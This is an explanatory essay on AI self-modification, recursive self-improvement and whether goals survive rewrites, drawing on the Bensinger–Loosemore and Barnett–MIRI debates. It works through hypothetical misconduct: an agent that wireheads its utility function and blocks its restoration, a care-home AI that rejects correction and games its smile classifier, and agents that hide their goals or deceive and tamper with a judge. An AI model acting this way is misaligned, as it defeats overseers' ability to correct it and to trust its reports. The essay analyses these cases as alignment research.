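# Self-modification in AI systems and the stability of human values

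## What does it mean for an AI to modify itself?

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own weights, code, memory, decision rule or goals, or to the successor that replaces it. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that a machine altering its own instructions is a mechanism for learning, though he added that this did not get anyone very far (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with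 popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" for such a process, in which the system also improves whatever produces its later improvements. The first version of such a system, written by people, is called a seed AI, and each modified version is called a successor.

Self-modification bears on human values because people find it hard to write down what they want. If an AI could understand human desires only after rewriting itself many times, its goal would have to survive the rewrites that came before that understanding. This raises three questions: whether the system would want to keep its goal, whether it could, and whether the goal was right in the first place. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others, since an agent might perfectly preserve a bad goal.

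### A chess player and its parts

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits a move as a line of text and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won.

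The agent's history is everything it has done and observed so far. Its belief is a rule that takes the history and a proposed action and returns probabilities for what comes next, for instance how likely the opponent is to take the bishop. Its policy takes the history and returns the next action. Its utility function takes the history and returns a number for how much the agent prefers it, and for this agent the number is simply the latest reward. To score a whole course of events, Everitt and colleagues add up the utilities step by step with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

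total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a win ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a win now.

An agent assigns utility to outcomes, and expected utility to the choices it makes before it knows the outcome. We can ignore the discount here and give a win a utility of 1 and anything else 0. If the agent believes that a queen sacrifice wins 70% of the time and a quiet move 60%, the expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.6, so it sacrifices the queen. If it comes to believe after more games that the sacrifice wins only 40% of the time, it will play the quiet move instead. Its belief and behaviour have changed, but it still assigns a win a utility of 1.

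The agent in the same example has two kinds of goal. Winning is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Keeping the queen is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only while it helps to win, and a good player readily abandons it when it doesn't. Getting better at chess is also an instrumental goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless this tendency is explicitly counteracted.

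The agent's improvement process is a fourth part, separate from its belief, policy and utility function. It might be a routine that picks out lost games and adjusts the agent's estimates to fit them. If an engineer replaced that routine, the agent would play exactly as before until the new routine made its first changes.

Everitt and colleagues then give their chess-playing agent a bug to exploit. The text interface accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. After that command, the agent rates every position as perfect, and the only thing left for it to do is stop anyone from restoring the old function. Whether an agent would send the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future, and they go on to prove theorems about this.

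In one formal model of self-modification, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of what the agent will be at the next step. In one version of the model the agent chooses its next policy, and in the other it chooses its next utility function. An agent that always chooses the policy it already has is non-modifying. The model deliberately allows the agent to make any such change at any time, which no real system can do.

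They also show that any policy is the best policy for some utility function, such as one that gives the maximum score whenever the latest action matches the policy. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's goal has changed or only its way of acting. This is a practical problem for systems whose goals nobody wrote down.

### Why ordinary learning does not count

Suppose two chess agents each answer an opening differently on Friday than on Monday. One runs Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move in each position and adjusts the estimates after every result. The other has sent a command that replaced its learning rule. Only the second has modified its policy in the formal sense. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent using Q-learning, or a related method called SARSA, follows a single policy throughout, even though its map from positions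 to moves changes.

By definition, a policy takes the whole history as its input, including all the games played so far. An agent that answers one way after a hundred games and another way after a thousand is therefore still following one policy, which the designer fixed by choosing the learning rule.

Whether a program modifies itself depends on what one counts as part of the agent, since a program that rewrites itself can also be described as one program running on one history. Everitt and colleagues draw the distinction by including the next policy among the things the agent chooses. The distinction is still useful because a designer who understands a fixed learning rule can reason about every policy the rule might produce, but once the agent can replace the rule, the designer has to reason about the replacements as well.

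In the formal sense, self-modification doesn't require intent, or even code. For example, a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is at the other extreme. It may rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

### The same parts in a language model

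A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, combine with the text it is reading to determine what it pursues and refuses. No separate line of code holds its utility function, so a change to the weights can shift its beliefs, its policy and whatever serves as its goals all at once. There also isn't always a clear, fixed rule for separating learning from self-modification. For these systems, it is more useful to define self-modification loosely, as any lasting change that the system makes to itself.

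| What changes | What it is | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that store what the model has learned | Developers, through training; in a few experiments the model itself |
| Prompts and memory | Instructions that the model reads before it acts, and notes that it keeps between tasks | Developers and users write most prompts; an agent can write its own notes |
| Scaffold | The code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent | Developers, or the agent where it may edit its own code |
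| Successor | The next model, which replaces the present one | Developers and AI systems together |

The distinction in the last column is less clear for some systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025, rewrites its own code. In SEAL, by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, the model writes its own training data, and a training procedure then uses that data to update the model.

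It is newer for a model to change its own weights directly, and the evidence is thin. The Rio Times describes a preprint of 16 November 2026 in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, its graded answers to a set of maths problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could run itself up to twenty times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing the result. Under the second of two protocols, it submitted an edit in three of the eight reported sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had not seen, another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained half a point, too little to distinguish from luck. This is plainly self-modification, but it is not yet recursive, because every session started from the original weights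 and no gain built on an earlier one. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

Two weeks earlier, a group at MIT had reported a much larger jump. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra changed another model and left itself unchanged, so this was engineering by an AI rather than self-modification.

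### Improving the improver

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, give recursive self-improvement an exact definition. They start from the fact that experience never settles by itself what to learn, because many policies fit the same data. The preferences that choose among those policies are the inductive bias, B. In practice B covers the model's starting point, its training objective, the rules for selecting data and the optimisation procedure. A learning system A with bias B and experience E then yields a policy:

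h = A(B, E)

In conventional machine learning people choose B and leave it alone. Recursive self-improvement adds a bias update function, U, which has nothing to do with utility. Pu and colleagues write one full cycle of improvement, numbered t, as two steps:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), with A working under the bias Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In the first step, the system learns a new policy from new experience. In the second, the update function takes feedback F on performance and earlier attempts at improvement, and produces a new bias and a new version of itself. The new version governs the next cycle. Each part keeps its old value unless the system accepts a revision to it.

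Their example is an agent that writes software and keeps submitting patches without testing them. It can change h by adding a standing instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. A reminder that lasts for a single submission is a temporary adjustment and does not count. It can change B by changing the rule that selects its training examples, so that later training includes more corrected cases of missed tests. This affects only the policies it learns afterwards. Or it can change U by revising such selection rules through a search over several candidates, instead of adjusting them directly from failure counts. For the chess player, the corresponding changes would be a new habit at the board, a new rule for choosing which lost games to study, and a new method for finding such rules.

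Much self-adjusting software does not meet this standard. Systems that learn how to learn, or that search automatically for the best learning algorithm, change how they learn under a fixed rule. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that mutate them, but by a prescribed procedure. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, comes closer because one part of it can modify both the agent doing the task and its own procedure for improving that agent.

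The task objective and the outside tests for accepting a change stay the same in all three versions of the coding agent, so a system can fully meet the definition without changing its stated purpose. But the definition also allows changes to the training objective, which is part of B. A system free to revise all of B could change what it trains its successors to pursue.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term differently. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, recursive self-improvement usually means full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Pu and colleagues allow the process to include human approval, so a small program that revises its own updater under supervision could meet their definition but not AISI's. AISI's definition could also cover a company whose AI did all the research by one unchanging method, which Pu and colleagues' definition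 could exclude.

### How far AI now builds AI

On either definition, the most consequential case is AI systems helping to train their successors at the large AI companies. AISI describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

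Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most figures about itself. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own rating from September 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the research, a question on which Anthropic had been more cautious. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI help, but the company did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

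The estimates then rose within weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In November, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, the nonprofit METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Part of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 reflects better data rather than faster research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

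METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff reported working about twelve times as fast, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. Infobae also gives two reasons why the estimate of a doubling may be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

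METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot examine that evidence. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some sceptics objected to the lack of open evidence, while others credited the progress to spending on computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but readers outside Anthropic have to take that largely on trust.

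The doubling matters because Anthropic had tied commitments to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the test in the company's safety policy. The test is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than extra computing power. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the test. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the evidence shows that the company already has.

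None of this is yet a system that improves itself unaided. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff told METR AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, with some signs of a larger autonomous role soon. In the survey's terms, Claude does much of the work of changing h and some of the work on B, while U still consists largely of people deciding what to try next and what to keep. AISI expects each generation to shape the next more strongly as AI does a larger share of the work.

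## Why would an AI able to serve human desires already have rewritten itself?

People rarely say all of what they want, so an AI that served their desires well would have to know a good deal that nobody had told it. A seed AI would not know it. According to one line of argument, the system could close that gap only by changing itself many times, and it would make the early changes before it understood people at all. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

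1. Serving human desires takes a detailed model of them, because instructions leave most of what people want unsaid.
2. The seed AI lacks that model.
3. It gains the model through self-modification.
4. Until it has the model, the criterion that its programmers wrote guides its changes.
5. So its goal must survive large changes that it makes before it understands what the goal was for.

Most of this argument comes from Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Bensinger did not number the steps, and he took the third for granted.

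### What a wish leaves out

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the first premise with an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it reaches a future that scores well on a function the user has specified. As a safeguard, any future in which the user presses a "Regret Button" gets a huge negative score, so the machine should avoid whatever would upset the user that much. In the story, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. That future scores very well because the function penalizes pressing the button, not the outcomes the user would regret.

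A human helper would have filled in what was left unstated without being asked. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that this unstated part is large, because human values are complex and hard to specify. They support this with thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from moral psychology, neuroeconomics and the psychology of motivation. The problem is urgent because of a proposal they also describe, which is to give an AI our goals before it improves itself beyond our control.

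Their evidence concerns how hard it is to write values down, not how hard it would be for a machine to learn them. The first premise requires only that values are hard to write down. The second follows easily if people write a seed AI by hand, as most of these authors pictured.

### Wouldn't a dangerous AI know what we meant?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought this kind of worry was self-defeating. Suppose someone tells a superintelligent machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that a machine so confused about pleasure would be just as confused about electricity and weapons, and so would never have become powerful.

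Bensinger grants that a superintelligence would understand us, perhaps better than we understand ourselves, but he denies that this understanding would determine what it does. In terms of the earlier chess player example, the AI's knowledge of what people want is part of its beliefs, and its utility function may not use that knowledge. An AI could predict exactly how its programmers would object to a plan and still rate the plan highest.

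The obvious repair is to make the AI's goal depend on its understanding. Bensinger distinguishes three ways to give a machine human values:

- **Method A:** work out how sentences get their meaning in general, build a system that follows the real meaning of its instructions, and then tell it to satisfy our preferences.
- **Method B:** work out what it is for anyone to prefer something, and program the system to discover human preferences and satisfy them.
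- **Method C:** work out the human preferences ourselves and write them in.

People who expect intelligence to make an AI safe automatically are relying on method A. Bensinger raises seven problems with it, four of which concern the difficulty of language. Meaning may be thousands of unrelated problems with no single solution. A theory of meaning may first require a theory of preference, so starting with meaning would save no work. Language may be messier than ethics, or vary more from person to person. Even if meaning is easier than ethics, it may still be extremely hard, since ordinary concepts have no tidy definitions. These objections look much weaker now because language models handle everyday meaning well.

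The other three don't depend on language being hard. A seed AI that doesn't yet understand instructions can't obey an instruction to start understanding them. A system that understands a command perfectly may still carry it out in a way that ignores what the speaker cared about, because "do what you're told" can be satisfied in many ways. And nobody can ask a superintelligence which code to build it from, because that code has to be written before the superintelligence exists.

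### The seed comes first

Most of the essay's argument depends on that last problem. Programmers write the seed's utility function when both they and the seed understand human values least. Their imperfect understanding still determines what the finished system does, long after the system understands those values better than they did.

Bensinger argues that instructing an AI to drop its old values and become friendly once it is clever enough to understand friendliness would not be enough by itself, because someone has to turn that instruction into code. By "friendly" he means reliably good for people. The initial AI starts without an understanding of what the programmers mean by friendliness, so they must give it criteria for recognising what it should become. To write accurate criteria, they would need to have already solved the problem they hoped to hand over to the AI. If the criteria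 are slightly off, the system will skilfully turn itself into whatever fits them.

Bensinger allows that programmers might not have to list every human value, since their code could point at their true intentions and leave the AI to discover what those are. He insists only that pointing accurately enough is itself the solution. Value learning is an attempt to write such a pointer. The agent is uncertain what it should value and treats evidence about people as evidence about what it should value.

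Bensinger also expected machines to become good at rewriting software before anyone knew how to write the pointer. Far more people worked on AI's abilities than on its safety. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, while friendliness helps with hardly any, so a design with a small flaw in its goals would more likely keep its intelligence than its friendliness. Intelligence is also easier to test, because a program either solves a problem or doesn't, and there is no comparable test for answers to moral dilemmas. Building AIs that are good at programming is enough to start an intelligence explosion, he argues, and a good programmer need not know much about ethics, as many human programmers show.

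### Loosemore's reply

Loosemore replied that Bensinger had misread him. His argument was about an AI that sincerely pursues human happiness and then picks an action that every person on Earth says would make them unhappy, and he had not claimed that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous. He asked why a system that cannot see that conflict would reason flawlessly everywhere else, including in its plans to stop people from switching it off. Anyone who thinks the incoherence would be limited to that one conflict has to show why.

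Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, traces the disaster stories to one type of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores knowledge as explicit statements, keeps its goals in a separate module, and chooses whatever maximises expected utility. He argues that the system in these stories also has a hidden trait, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once it reaches a conclusion, it acts on it, and no evidence makes it doubt its reasoning. An intelligent system would know that its abstract terms have blurry edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to cut a search short. It would therefore know that it is fallible but behave as if it were not. If its programmers explained that the plan to put humans on a dopamine drip came from a design error, the story would work only if the system replied that it didn't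 care.

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore reports that Omohundro, whose paper on AI drives he was attacking, readily agreed in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the systems under discussion. This is only Loosemore's account of the conversation, and it wouldn't settle the matter even if Omohundro confirmed it.

Whether there is a contradiction depends on what the goal code refers to. If it refers to human happiness, whatever that turns out to be, the programmers' protest is strong evidence that the plan will fail, and a system that ignores it is reasoning badly, as Loosemore says. But if the code refers to the output of software meant to detect happiness, the protest is evidence only that the programmers wanted something else. The system can believe them, admit that it makes mistakes, and still correctly conclude that the plan gets the highest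 score. Loosemore assumes a system that already has the right goal, and Bensinger objects that nobody knows how to give it one.

Loosemore predicts that an AI that noticed the contradiction in its design would modify itself into what he calls a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which a great many small elements settle together under many weak constraints and no single explicit goal controls the system. He cites the roughly seven billion humans as working examples. In the 2014 abstract, the system makes itself safe, but in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the paper, Loosemore expects it to become "less unstable, and (probably) safer."

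Both men expect the AI to rewrite itself, but they disagree about the direction. Loosemore's own definition makes it hard to find a motive for the change he expects. A Canonical Logical AI chooses whatever maximises expected utility, so it would adopt the new design only if it expected more utility from it by its existing measure. Discomfort at an inconsistency could drive the change only if someone had built in a preference for consistency that outranked the goal.

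### One wrong criterion and three rewrites

Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's example of programmers who train a network to recognise smiling people, use it as an AI's measure of happiness, and end up with a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces.

A hypothetical care home installs an AI to keep its residents content. Nobody can write down what contentment is, so the programmers train an image classifier to recognise smiles. The AI's criterion is the number of minutes a day in which the classifier finds a smiling face in a resident's room. The AI may rewrite any part of itself, but it adopts a rewrite only if it expects the change to increase that number.

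| Version | What the rewrite improved | Best plan it can find | Smiling minutes per room per day | Effect on residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Nothing yet | Play each resident's favourite music | 40 | Pleasant |
| First successor | Planning over weeks | Arrange more family visits | 70 | Better still |
| Second successor | Its model of people | Have staff keep asking for a smiling photograph | 150 | Irritating |
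| Third successor | Its model of its own classifier | Hang posters of smiling faces opposite the cameras | 1,440 | None |

The seed and its first successor would pass any reasonable test. Every plan they can find that produces more smiles also produces more contentment, so the programmers see a system that works and keeps improving.

The second successor has the detailed model of human desires that the argument began by asking for. It knows that the residents hate the photographs and that the programmers meant contentment all along. It could now replace its criterion with the right one. But a successor that aimed at contentment would go back to arranging family visits, for 70 smiling minutes, and the old criterion, which still decides which rewrites to adopt, prefers 150. The system rejects the correction because of how it scores corrections, and understands perfectly well what it is rejecting.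 (Whether a rational agent has to judge changes to its goals in this way is disputed.)

The third successor finds that a poster counts as a face. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so it can't do any better.

The last version pursues exactly what the seed pursued, with no value drift along the way, so it would have received a perfect score on a test for goal stability. This meets the requirement in step 5 that the goal survive the rewrites.

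Loosemore's remedy is to add checking code, which compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. How well this works depends on how the code is written. Suppose the system earns a bonus worth 500 smiling minutes whenever the programmers approve of its plan. Family visits then score 570 and the photographs 150, so the second successor behaves well. But the posters score 1,440 without approval, so the third successor still hangs them.

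A veto is stronger, because if the system may act only on plans that the programmers have already approved, they would reject the posters, provided that someone described them honestly. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI told to keep its programmers satisfied might rewire their brains, and Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking with them. That is a fair question if the programmers have a real veto. But the third successor could ask permission to brighten the rooms with cheerful portraits, and the programmers might well say yes. To prevent this, someone would also have to write the part of the check that establishes whether the programmers understood what they were approving.

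Loosemore could answer that the example guarantees failure by giving the system only one criterion. If the system had hundreds of weak constraints, the posters would probably violate several of them. This objection to the design is reasonable and bears directly on the fourth premise.

### Two premises that depend on how people build AI

The third premise, that the seed gains its model of human desires by modifying itself, is a prediction about engineering, and there are other ways to gain that model. Developers could train it into the system before the system can change itself. The system could also learn under a fixed rule, like the chess player that used Q-learning, or ask people what they want. Which route AI takes is an empirical question, and the obvious evidence to examine is language models, which learned about people from text while developers ran the training.

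The third premise also means different things under different definitions of self-modification, so the argument has to use the same definition throughout. On the loose definition, where any lasting change counts, an assistant that notes down that a user has become a vegetarian has modified itself. The premise is then almost certainly true, but the conclusion is no longer alarming, because such a note can easily leave the assistant's goals unchanged. On the strict definition, where the agent chooses its own next policy or utility function, the conclusion is as serious as Bensinger thought, but the premise is open to doubt.

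The fourth premise, that a written criterion guides the changes, assumes a goal-directed design with an identifiable measure of success. Bensinger's seed and the care-home system both have such a measure. But even in 2013, people close to this debate doubted that AI would be built that way. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One participant thought the fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow algorithms, and added that this is very different from what someone would build with safety in mind from the start.

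A system without a written criterion isn't necessarily safe. Something still determines which changes it makes and keeps, but nobody can read what that is and find a mistake in it, as the care-home programmers could have done with their criterion. So the worry behind the fourth premise can remain even if the premise is false, although the worry is then harder to state exactly.

Designs also differ in how much harm a small error does. Bensinger treats friendliness as all or nothing, on the grounds that a half-good being that edits its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60%. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that even minor flaws are a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes and optimises for them very hard. But it denies that anyone needs to build such a system, and aims instead for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, which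 tolerates far more error. If the care-home AI only carried out requests from staff and had no measure of its own to maximise, a faulty smile detector would produce some bad reports until someone fixed it. The two positions are compatible, since Bensinger describes what happens if people build the strong optimiser and the reply recommends building the instruction-follower. The reply would still need to give good reasons to think that an instruction-follower would remain one while it rewrote itself.

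### A fact about history or a condition of respect

The claim that an AI able to serve human desires would already have rewritten itself has two readings that are easy to confuse. The historical reading is that any such AI will have changed itself a great deal by the time it can serve us. The constitutive reading is that changing itself is part of respecting human values, so an AI that had never done so could not respect them.

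The premises support only the historical reading. According to them, a system that starts out ignorant acquires a detailed model of people by modifying itself. If they are true, a capable AI will have rewritten itself many times. That history would explain how the AI gained its ability, but it wouldn't be part of what the ability is, just as years of study usually explain a person's fluency in Finnish but aren't part of what it means to be fluent.

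Suppose an AI rewrites itself a thousand times and ends up with an excellent understanding of human desires and the right goal. Engineers then copy the finished program onto a new machine. The copy has never modified itself, but it has the same model of people and the same goal as the original, so it would treat people in exactly the same way. If the original respects human values, then the copy does too, which means that respecting human values can't consist in having rewritten oneself.

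An AI that respects people has to keep up with them when they change their minds. An assistant that kept serving meat to the new vegetarian, for example, would not be respecting that person's wishes. But keeping up requires only that the system's beliefs about people change, and an agent can revise its beliefs every day under one fixed learning rule and one fixed goal. An argument from people's changing minds would support the constitutive reading only if it showed that an AI cannot keep up without also replacing its learning rule or its goal, and the five steps don't cover that.

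## Have language models learned human values without rewriting themselves?

Language models learned in detail what people want while developers were modifying them. In Bensinger's argument, by contrast, the seed AI rewrites itself first and understands people later. Training changes a model extensively, since it starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, but people choose the training data, start the run and can stop it.

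### How training produces a model of human values

The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A number called the loss then measures how badly it predicted:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

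A model training on the sentence "Nobody visited him on his birthday, and he felt lonely" might give "lonely" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3 on that word. The training procedure works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability later reaches 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

A language model learns what loneliness is, and that people dislike it, by predicting text rather than by being told. People write constantly about what they want, what they regret and what they hold against each other, and a model with no grasp of these things will predict that writing badly. Training therefore produces a predictor of all kinds of people. It can continue a swindler's letter as fluently as a nurse's, because both occur in the training text and the loss is computed the same way for both.

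In the second stage, developers train the model to behave in particular ways. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model adapted to give each answer a single score, r. A standard formula connects the scores to the choices:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

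If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Once the scores fit the recorded choices, developers use them to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

A written constitution, which is a list of principles in ordinary language, can replace some of the human comparisons. A model judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Anthropic trains Claude partly in this way. The method depends on pretraining, because a model can't apply a principle such as "don't be condescending" unless it has already learned what people find condescending.

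Pretraining avoids Bensinger's problem of a seed AI that can't yet understand instructions, because pretraining doesn't use any. It also isn't self-modification in the strict sense, since the model never chooses its next policy. Training on a constitution is closer to self-modification, because the model's own judgments help shape the changes, but developers write the principles and decide whether to keep the result.

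### What GPT-4 was supposed to show

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic than they had been. His case depends on a distinction between understanding human values and identifying them. A system that only understands them might lie about them or stay silent. He defines solving value identification as having an explicit function that people can consult, which judges how good an outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would.

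Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant instead of what they literally typed. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

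He says that MIRI expected two hard problems, specifying a function that matches human judgment and getting an AI to care about it, and that the first has turned out to be easier than MIRI made it sound. Many readers thought his claim was broader, but he does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

The care home's programmers could describe each plan to a language model and ask whether the plan would leave the residents better off, instead of relying on a smile detector. The model would give the posters of smiling faces a very low rating.

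In the comments on Barnett's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, asked whether Barnett was roughly proposing to use a model's judgments as the reward for training a more capable agent. Barnett said he basically was, with caveats, and gave the general strategy a more than 50% chance of working to his own satisfaction. The strategy assumes there is a way to make the agent adopt the goal that its reward describes. Barnett added that, for a superintelligence, people would also need a way to supervise work they could no longer judge unaided.

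### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He argued that wishes have a great deal of hidden detail, all of which has to get into an AI's preferences, and that predicting the detail correctly does not put it there. Soares pointed to the abstract of his own paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." Bensinger granted that Barnett's function is more than skill with language, but said that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the problem and didn't expect it to solve much.

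MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, gives some support to both sides. It warns that a system that can work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them, as the replies maintain. It also says that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible, if not impossible, a difficulty Barnett thinks has shrunk. The agenda then suggests having machines learn values from training data, much as they learn to recognise cats, and language models later did something like this.

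Two concessions matter more to the argument about self-modification than who said what. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be as good with language as GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general. Soares accepted that language models don't raise one possible worry, that humanity would be completely foreign to a simple seed AI that had grown up with little exposure to people. He didn't recall anyone relying on that worry, but the third premise relies on something close to it.

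On MIRI's side of the discussion, one explanation for why caring is so much harder to instil than knowledge is that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about economics too, so pressure to get one right helps with the other. But indifference to human welfare doesn't make a system any worse at astrophysics.

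A commenter writing as 1a3orn objected that developers decide which errors training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as it penalizes false beliefs.

MIRI's side replied with a thought experiment in which developers train an agent to fill the universe with diamonds. The agent wants to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It behaves perfectly in training, so nothing corrects its goal. Instilling half of human values through training also creates no extra pressure to acquire the other half.

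1a3orn disagreed about the halves, because feedback gets finer as a system improves. Once a system has learned not to lie, for instance, training can correct it for refusing to lie to Nazis. This is a good answer for conduct that developers can observe, but it doesn't address the pi-calculating agent, whose conduct is flawless. Everitt and colleagues' result that any policy is optimal for some utility function raises the same difficulty, since training scores behaviour and several goals can produce the same behaviour.

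Kokotajlo raised this ambiguity about Barnett's strategy when he asked which of three goals the trained agent would end up with. In the care home, with a language model as the judge, they would come apart like this:

| Goal that training might produce | Would it tamper with the judge's software to get a higher score? | Would it write a report that fools the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that the judge scores highly | Yes | Yes |
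| Plans that the judge would score highly if it were working normally | No | Yes |
| Plans that are good for the residents | No | No |

An agent with any of these goals would arrange family visits as long as it couldn't find a way to tamper or deceive. A better judge therefore removes the posters, but it doesn't show the programmers which of these goals their agent has.

### What would count as evidence

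The two sides also disagree about whether GPT-4's good answers are evidence of anything. An observation should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one theory than under its rival. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that making AI reliably pursue what people want is easy or hard. If good answers were 95% likely in the easy case and 90% likely in the hard one, seeing them would raise the probability of "easy" from 50% to only 51%. If they were just 30% likely in the hard case, it would rise to 76%. These figures are invented, but MIRI's account of its own expectations resembles the first calculation, and Barnett's account of MIRI's expectations resembles the second.

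Barnett asked his critics to name a moral judgment that people can make but that models would still be unable to make by, say, 2028. Soares instead proposed training a model only on data up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He considered even this test only loosely relevant, because a model could give an indirect answer and still be slightly wrong about how people reflect, and small errors of that kind could lead to very different futures.

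Bensinger wanted concrete examples of how good language skills would make people better able to control a superintelligence if one were eight years away. Vojta Kovarik agreed with MIRI that prediction had never been the issue. He thought that language models already care about people's preferences, but not robustly. He would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without adding filters to their inputs or outputs.

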